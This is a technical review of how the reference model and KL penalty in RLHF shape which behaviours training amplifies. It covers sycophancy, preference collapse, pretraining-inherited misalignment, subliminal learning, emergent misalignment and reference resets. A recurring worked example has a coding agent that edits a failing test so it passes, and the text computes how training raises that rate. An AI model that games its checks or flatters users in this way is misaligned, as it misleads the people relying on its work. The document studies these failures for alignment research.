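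Average rewards are not enough to predict whether training will make a behavior more or less common, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose that every agreeing response scores 1, while a correction scores 3 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If the reference agrees half the time, training with β = 2 raises agreement to 55%, but training with β = 0.5 lowers it to 15%, because the rare corrections that score 3 now receive most of the weight. A developer who tested only β = 2 could wrongly expect stronger training, with a lower β, to increase agreement too.

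### Sycophancy in reward models

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to the human comparisons. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one, then average over pairs. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses. The average and a simple count of wins can favour different types of response. If people prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs and only 1% of the time in the rest, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons but have a lower mean reward than correcting ones.

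They also conjecture, but have not tested, that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

Their experiments started with factual quiz questions. In some prompts the user offered a tentative guess, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with a question such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

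The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to a separate fine-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

This is good evidence about the direction of change, but it does not test the formula's predictions about size. As the researchers acknowledge, the measured gap may also partly reflect tone, because instructions to support the user produce more encouraging prose as well as more agreement. Some prompts, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, contain no false belief to correct.

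### A correction that adopts the reference's rate

Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the trained policy as little as possible. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief, where

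λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if the ordinary optimum would not raise sycophancy anyway.

For the coding agent, λ is 0.25·ln(3.19), or about 0.29. Subtracting it from the reward for editing the test lowers the rate of edits from 26% to exactly 10%. The agent then fixes the bug 86% of the time and reports failure 4% of the time.

That 10% is just what the reference happened to do. Shapira and colleagues set out to stop training from making sycophancy worse, and the limit does that. But nothing justifies the limit as a standard of behaviour. If a reference agrees with 40% of mistaken users and the reward favours agreement, the corrected model also agrees with 40% of them.

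Nothing in the mathematics ties the limit to p. For any chosen maximum rate c below the ordinary optimum's, the same reasoning gives

λ = β·ln[ (m₁/m₀) · (p/(1 − p)) · ((1 − c)/c) ].

For the coding agent, setting c to 0.1% gives the penalty of 1.47 found earlier, about five times the penalty needed to stay at the reference's own rate. Someone also has to choose c and defend the choice, which using the reference's rate avoids.

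Either version needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement, even when a response only implies it, and developers must know which prompts contain a false belief. A model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues also describe a simpler version with a single penalty for all prompts. It limits only average sycophancy, so sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test their correction, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

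### When the reward is right and the result is still skewed

Sycophancy spreads because the reward favours it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference can distort the result even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B by 60 to 40, and the reward model has learned exactly that. The reference favours A by 80 to 20. At β = 1, the trained model's preference is the product of the two, rescaled to add up to one:

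(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%.

The trained model's odds of choosing A are the reference's odds multiplied by people's odds, so 4 to 1 times 1.5 to 1 gives 6 to 1. If the reference had instead favoured B by 80 to 20, the trained model would choose A only 27% of the time, even though most people prefer A. The model reproduces people's 60:40 split only if the reference is indifferent between the two.

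Tuning β does not solve this. When the reference and the public both favour A, a larger β moves the result towards the reference's 80% and a smaller one moves it towards 100%, so no setting reaches 60%. When the two disagree, β ≈ 0.23 happens to give the right answer for this pair, but another pair would need a different value.

Replacing KL with a different divergence doesn't remove the bias either. Xiao and colleagues consider the family of f-divergences, which average some convex function of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For each of them, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, and the choice of divergence changes only this factor. If people are evenly split between A and B, both responses earn the same reward and therefore get the same factor, so the model keeps the reference's 80:20 preference under any of these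 divergences.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the developers want. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where an advisor should know what share of customers prefers each. But if 60% of users preferred an honest report of the failing test, that would be no reason to give a dishonest one 40% of the time.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference gives one response almost all the probability and the trained model does the same. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B and found that the reference's preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may be one cause, since longer texts have lower probabilities. This weakens the link to minority opinions, because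 a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, and a huge preference between two particular texts may be weak evidence of its preference between the opinions.

Their remedy drops the reference from the penalty and rewards variety instead, by adding −ln π(y) to each response's reward. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the reward model's preferences exactly. Without a reference, however, OPT-1.3B produced gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of about 2,344, against 7 with the usual penalty. The researchers therefore brought the reference back, but only to recognise ordinary language. The variety term applies to responses to which the reference assigns a reasonably high probability, and the usual KL penalty applies to the rest, so the reference does not settle which of two ordinary answers is better. This change cut the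 divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

The assumption of a perfect reward is generous, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models. If the reference and the reward model come from one family and both lean 80:20 the same way, the product rule at β = 1 gives 94:6, so the reward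 strengthens a lean it was supposed to correct.

Training can also overshoot its own target. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that maximizes average reward by following the gradient. The log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average. If A has probability 0.4, B has 0.2, and both earn 1 while everything else earns 0, the average is 0.6 and the two terms are 0.16 and 0.08. A pulls ahead of B although they are equally good. A KL penalty opposes this drift, and its exact optimum would keep A and B at two to one, but Sinha and colleagues stress that the pressure remains and that developers have to tune the penalty against it. They suggest dividing each reward by how often its outcome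 occurs. In a small grid world with several equally good goals, this cut the error in the distribution of outcomes from 0.028 to 0.003. For open-ended text, someone would first have to decide which responses count as the same outcome.

### Good behaviour that the reference lacks

A reference can also be flawed because it never does something it should, such as asking the user what a failing test is meant to check. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can add the missing behavior, drawing mostly on experiments in mathematics.

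The usual test of whether training gives a model new abilities is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models often catch up when both get many. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if the trained model is no better at large k, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. Training has extended the model's abilities if it now solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of attempts.

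*Echo Chamber* (2025) supports the first view with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of data. Reinforcement learning amplified one style of answer from the mixture and suppressed the others.

If training only made a model more confident in its existing preferences, developers could get the same benefit without a task reward by training the model towards its own most probable responses. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this. On one set of mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training, because the most probable texts are often very short. The same model trained on correct answers reached 66.9% and stayed there. The task reward was consistently better on harder problems with a newer model.

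Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced much of the gain from reinforcement learning to individual tokens. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Only making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of it. Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which had lost some variety.

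Both sides can cite this result. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so most of the ability was already there. But the solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, and the other 4% amounts to roughly 250 choices the base model would not have ranked first. If it gave each of them a probability of 20%, it would produce that particular series about once in 10^175 attempts. Many other series might work equally well, but a solution that rare is, in practice, outside the reference's support.

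Other work finds gains that are hard to explain as reweighting alone. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned functions f and g separately, without any examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models built new multi-step strategies during reinforcement learning, but only after pretraining on data that arranged the simple steps into short chains. A control model whose pretraining included the simple steps equally often, but not in chains, did not reliably develop such strategies.

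Qu argues that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If complete solutions already appear in its samples, training amplifies them. If the model has every component skill but never combines them, training may or may not find the combination. If it lacks the skills, developers have to teach those first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that performed every component reliably still failed to improve, because no complete solution ever appeared during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills, enough for complete solutions to appear occasionally, then allowed large gains.

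These findings fit the formula for the optimum when the model learns from many problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would find the solution once in ten billion attempts, so training on that problem alone would never reward it. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to nine in ten, the model will solve the hard problem 35% of the time. Knowing that the reference gave the solution a positive probability would not have helped anyone predict that improvement.

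No model with a stated size in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how far the largest training runs can go. At any size, training can reward only what the policy samples. An agent that can ask good questions in conversation but never asks one about a failing test probably has the component skills but does not combine them. Developers could train the agent on some examples of such questions before reinforcement learning starts. If they then copy the reference from the resulting model, the reference changes too.

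### Flaws that begin in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems shapes how a model behaves when it plays an AI system. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. In two of them, about 1% of the data was invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training.

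| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it extended to scenarios they did not cover. The bad documents had a small effect, limited to the scenarios they covered.

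All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which reduced the inherited flaw but didn't remove it. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The factor p(1 − p) cannot explain the difference, because it is almost the same at 45% and 51%.

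The timing of good documents made only a small difference. Adding them only in a final 1% of training left the post-trained model making bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Developers could therefore improve an existing base model before making it a reference. However, the experiments used two-option questions and only one training run per condition. The safety data in post-training also dealt mainly with misuse by people, while the test scenarios involved deception and power-seeking by the AI, so better-matched training might have reduced bad choices further.

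*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. Researchers fine-tune two pretrained models on each other's instruction data, then measure 32 biases to see whether the results group by pretrained model or by instruction data. The paper concludes that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise cites evidence that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove than those learned in later training.

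An inherited difference can also escape the checks that developers would normally run on a reference and still change how the model responds to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took two copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining one on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety data. After identical fine-tuning, the copies closely matched in following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. Identical DPO then changed their refusal rates by different amounts, and so did reinforcement learning.

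### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example of their design, in which a teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats too, although cats never appear in the data.

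Cloud and colleagues attributed this to a shared starting point. If student and teacher began with the same weights, a training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that a shared starting point is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not required, though models with more in common pass on much more. They used small Pythia models, whose makers had released versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. The table counts students that ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

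| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second family, OLMo, the effect was again largest when both models were the same, with a median rise of 9.6 points. Models that shared only their starting weights showed a rise of 2.1 points, no more than models that shared neither weights nor training corpus, so starting weights may play a special role only in Pythia. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while updating all of a model's weights, which contradicts the claim that it is an artefact of LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the network.

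One of their set-ups closely resembles a KL penalty. The student wrote ordinary text, the teacher assigned probabilities to each next token, and training reduced KL(student ‖ teacher). The teacher's preferences passed to the student even though the researchers screened the text for the animal and related words. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. In a related version, removing animal names from the calculation greatly weakened the transfer, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

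A KL penalty minimizes the same quantity, with the reference as the teacher. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so it already has the reference's traits and there is nothing to pass on. But if developers first train a trait out of the policy and keep the old model as the reference, the penalty could bring some of that trait back, even on prompts unrelated to it. Tang and colleagues did not test a penalty combined with a reward, and the reward might outweigh such a weak signal.

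### Narrow training and hidden flaws

Later training can also bring out bad behaviour that a model rarely showed before. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on bad work in one narrow field, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning examples don't cover those subjects, so researchers have looked for the source in what the model already knew. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may partly undo earlier safety training and let patterns from pretraining return. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work by Vetter and colleagues that traces the personas involved to documents in the pretraining data.

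Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment on GPT-4o and studied 12 open models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, using more than a million responses. The broad misbehaviour appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In a second test, on medical data, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Early stopping is therefore useful, but it failed in a third of those cases, and it does not show that the underlying pattern is gone from the models that behave well. Better pretraining data did not clearly help either. Tice and colleagues tried their good documents against emergent misalignment and reported negative results.

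Further training on good examples can hide such a flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned in this way and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data.

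Studies of networks' internal workings suggest how this can happen. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several that found that fine-tuning acts as a thin layer over existing abilities. In one of them, by Lee and colleagues (2024), DPO taught the model to bypass a pretrained ability, which remained intact. If developers froze the repaired GPT-4o as a reference, its rate of misaligned answers would be close to zero on ordinary prompts and well above zero on prompts that look like the old training data. By the p(1 − p) rule, a reward that happened to favour those answers would amplify them little on ordinary prompts and much more on prompts that resemble the old data.

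## References that are moved, reset or dropped during training

The formulas so far assume a fixed reference. Many developers now replace the reference during training or train without one. Either choice changes how far a flaw in the starting model can spread and whether the usual measurements will show it spreading.

### Why developers change the reference

A KL penalty with a fixed reference limits how far reward can rise. Training settles where another nat of divergence would add less than β of reward. For the coding agent at β = 0.25, this happens at an average proxy reward of 0.83, although 1.0 is possible.

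Long responses make the limit tighter, because the penalty adds up across tokens even when β is tiny. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens and departs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, its total divergence is 1,000 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is one point, which is as much as a pass-or-fail reward usually gives for a correct answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective.

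The usual remedy is a reference reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. NVIDIA used resets in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) to keep training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. In the first run, training eventually became unstable and validation scores fell. After the researchers reset the reference, cleared the optimizer's stored state and continued with the same settings, the scores rose again. Later resets often coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt, so the final gains are weak evidence for the effect of resets alone.

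Developers differ on when to reset. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes replacing the reference every 400 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reset it whenever the KL loss passed 0.2. They wanted a model that reasoned mostly in English to reason in the user's language, so they intended a large departure from the reference, which the original penalty slowed down.

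Their rule is reasonable for that task but risky in general. Lambert notes that developers watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A rule that resets the reference when the KL reaches 0.2 also returns the KL to zero, whatever caused the rise.

### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose that training reaches its optimum in every round, and that the reference for each round is the policy from the round before. By the formula for the KL-regularized optimum, the policy after round k is

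π_k(y) ∝ π_(k−1)(y)·exp( r(y)/β ).

Substituting the same expression for π_(k−1), then for π_(k−2), and so on back to the original reference π_0, gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp( k·r(y)/β ) = π_0(y)·exp( r(y)/(β/k) ).

So k rounds with coefficient β have the same optimum as one round with coefficient β/k. The original reference is still a factor in the result, but each round weakens it relative to the reward.

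The table shows the coding agent over three rounds at β = 0.25. As before, an edited test earns a proxy reward of 1.0 but is worth nothing to the user.

| Round | Edits the test | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | – | 0 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
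| 3 | 65% | 0.08 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The divergence from the original reference has more than tripled since round 1, and the true value has halved, but someone who saw only the divergence from the latest reference would think that training was settling down. The three steps sum to 0.47 nats, less than half the divergence from the original, because KL divergences along a path do not add up as distances do. By round 10 the agent edits the test 99.8% of the time, and the last step adds less than 0.001 nats.

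A better starting reference delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the starting reference edits tests only 0.1% of the time, the rate is 0.3% after one round, 1.6% after three and 81% after ten.

Resets amplify good behaviour in the same way. Suppose the agent originally asks what the test should check in one run out of a million, and the designers give that question a reward of 1.2. The question is still extremely rare after one round at β = 0.25, but after 15 rounds the agent asks it 62% of the time. Developers therefore have good reason to reset the reference if they trust the reward, and to avoid resets if they rely on the reference to make up for a bad reward.

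### Why resets can beat a lower β

If the β/k result fully explained the effect of resets, developers could lower β instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summarizing Reddit posts. They treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies, so they could measure both rewards throughout training. The table shows how often the large reward model scored each model's summaries above the human-written ones.

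| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets every 200 steps at β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were about the same, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. With the fixed reference, no value of β matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β in stages, to β/2, β/3 and so on, has the same optimum as resetting at every stage. This did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

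Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the path training takes. They argue that a policy exploiting the proxy's errors often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to its weights loses a lot of reward. The proxy tends to be more accurate in flatter regions. In each round, the gradient grew as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's error on the policy's own responses all shrank. A reset then starts the next round from this flatter region, and the new penalty keeps the policy near it, which lowering β in stages does not do.

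The measurements support this account, but the theory behind it assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy can be flat and wrong in some regions. The edited test may well be such a region, because any edit that makes the test pass gets the full proxy reward, however the agent writes it, so small changes to the policy don't lower the reward.

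On a broader set of instructions, resets beat the ordinary penalty at only one of three Qwen model sizes, scoring 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Penalizing the size of the gradient directly, without a reference, did best at every size, with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. This suggests that resets, when they help, do so by improving the search. It gives no reason to think that the newer reference is a better standard of behaviour than the old one.

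### Gradual, combined and corrective references

Developers can let the reference follow the policy continuously instead of resetting it at intervals. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) does this with an exponential moving average. After every update, the reference's weights become η times their old values plus (1 − η) times the policy's current weights, with η slightly below one.

In their equations, a moving reference limits the gap between policy and reference but not the policy's total change. Suppose the reward pushes the policy's weights one unit in the same direction at every update, and the penalty pulls them back by 0.01 units for each unit between policy and reference. With a fixed reference, the policy settles 100 units from its start. With a moving reference and η = 0.99, the gap settles at 50 units, but both policy and reference keep moving by half a unit per update.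 After 1,000 updates, the policy is about 525 units from its start.

Zhang and Ba combined the moving average with a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence. Together, these raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on one set of search questions from 29.7% to 45.8%. The headline figures don't show how much of each gain came from the moving reference and how much from the better estimate.

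*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* keeps a permanent link to the start by penalizing divergence from both the original model π_0 and the current policy π_t. With a share α of the penalty on the original, the two penalties are equivalent to a single one against the reference

π_0(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) / C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to one. On a test of helpfulness, this raised the win rate over the original model from 80.87% to 88.40%, or to 90.37% in a version that also limited the size of each update. A language model judged the answers.

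Unlike a reset, interpolation limits the total change. If every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the policy's log-ratio to the original by (1 − α) and then adds r/β, up to a constant. The log-ratio therefore converges to r/(αβ), the result of a single round with coefficient αβ. For the coding agent with β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, the rate of edited tests never passes 45%. With α = 0.1 the limit is 99.8%, so the protection depends on α, which developers may well choose for its effect on benchmark scores.

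Several models can also serve as references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties has the same optimum as one penalty against the weighted geometric mean of the references. If one reference edits tests 10% of the time and another 0.1%, weighting them equally produces a combined reference that edits tests about 1% of the time. Training at β = 0.25 then raises the rate to 3.2%. If the combined reference were instead the ordinary average of the two models' probabilities, the same training would raise the rate to 14%.

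A geometric mean lets any one reference nearly rule out a behaviour, which is useful when the references have different faults. But it can rule out good behaviour too. If one reference never asks the user a question, the combined reference never does either. The theorem doesn't establish which models should be references, and the combined reference keeps any fault they all share.

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) use the original model as a reference that corrects the policy's responses. They prompt it to fix the errors in each response and copy everything else word for word. The policy then trains on the corrected version as well as on the reward. A sound response comes back unchanged, so this constraint has little effect unless the response contains errors.

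With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reward levelled off early under an ordinary KL penalty, training without a constraint collapsed, and training with corrections kept improving. On four Python programming tests, a smaller model trained with corrections scored 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a strong existing method.

However, Ma and colleagues use a correction only if it earns more reward than the original response. They need some such filter because the original model's corrections more often make responses worse as the policy overtakes it. With this filter, the reference can still repair broken text, but it can't override a bad reward, which works against the coding agent's user. If the policy edits the test and the reference restores it and fixes the bug, the correction scores 0.8 and the original response scores 1.0, so training ignores the correction. If the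 policy honestly reports failure and the reference turns the report into an edited test, training uses the correction.

### Training with no penalty

The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 set β to zero, which removes the reference from the objective. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) says that the model's developers dropped the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also sets β to zero. Its developers, including Lambert, found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

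Some developers have kept the penalty for diverging from the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. NVIDIA's researchers kept a very small one (β = 0.0001) because it stabilized training and preserved variety in responses. They suggest that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models without fine-tuning, whereas their model could already reason coherently.

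A coefficient that small gives little protection against a change in behaviour that adds little KL divergence from the reference. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of editing the test over fixing the bug by exp(200), so the optimal agent practically always edits the test. *Euston* (2026), which describes training an 8-billion-parameter model not to accept false mathematical statements, uses the same coefficient and rightly concludes that it leaves the model so free to move that a separate test of its general abilities is essential.

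The main argument for dropping the penalty is that a program checking answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, first with a program checking the answers and then with a language model judging them. The model's accuracy before training was 37.5%.

| Method | Correct after training with a checking program | Correct after training with a language-model judge |
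|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference when the checking program gave the reward, but leaving it out was disastrous when the judge did. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The models were small and the judge was weak, but these results show that the penalty's value depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. A checking program can also be exploited if it is a test suite that the agent can edit.

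Developers can limit how long a policy trains on a reward they distrust, instead of how far it can move from the reference. The final stage of training for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but its developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

### What still keeps the policy near its start

Most recipes without a KL penalty still limit the size of each update, measured against the "old" policy, the recent copy that produced the current batch of responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that this copy changes as training proceeds, unlike the usual frozen reference. The usual method, clipping, stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it passes a set ratio.

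Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total. GLM-5's upper limit is a 28% rise in a token's probability over the old policy, and 19 such rises are enough to take a token from 1% to near certainty. The stated setting for DeepSeek-R1 allowed an elevenfold rise. If developers use each batch for only one update, clipping has no effect, because the policy has not changed since it generated the responses.

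Some researchers instead penalize KL divergence from the recent copy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in small models trained from scratch, removing this penalty made a standard method collapse when rewards were sparse. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compares several methods for keeping training stable when the responses come from a slightly older policy, and none of them penalizes divergence from the initial model. In one of its tests, the policy that generates the responses changes only once every 64 updates.

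Lambert explains why attention has moved to the recent copy. In long tasks with many tool calls, the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and some responses come from out-of-date versions of the policy. In TMax, instability increased in conversations of more than ten turns and was absent below five. GLM-5's developers ignore tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much and discard responses from versions that are too old. These measures keep training stable but do not help preserve the starting model's behavior.

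On-policy sampling (training on the policy's own responses) has more effect on what a model keeps. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original in KL divergence. The divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier skills, with an R² of 0.96. On-policy sampling fully accounted for reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

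The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can be large. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate with directions such as "north" and then tested it with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on this altered task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a model that mixes an old behaviour and a new one to explain part of the contrast. Supervised training on new examples alone lowers its loss by taking probability away from the old behaviour until none is left. Reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour keeps it. But such a target normally comes from a KL penalty, so this theorem doesn't show that training without the penalty (β = 0) is safe. The paper also finds that one reward-seeking method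 can lose the old behaviour completely if its KL penalty is too weak.

Other evidence shows that sampling alone doesn't preserve everything. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with a checking program and no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

GLM-5's developers found that training for one goal after another gradually eroded earlier skills, so they added a final stage to recover them. Saved models from earlier stages act as teachers. The policy writes responses to prompts from a teacher's own training, and each token earns the reward

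ln( π_teacher / π ).

The average of this reward over the policy's responses is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), and a KL penalty measures the same divergence. The developers left the reference policy out of reasoning training, then used several reference policies at the end, which they called teachers.

### Whether the reference is gone

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer includes the base model, which can lead to severe forgetting. Even without this explicit reference, the policy still starts as a copy of some model, and that model influences every choice that the reward leaves open.

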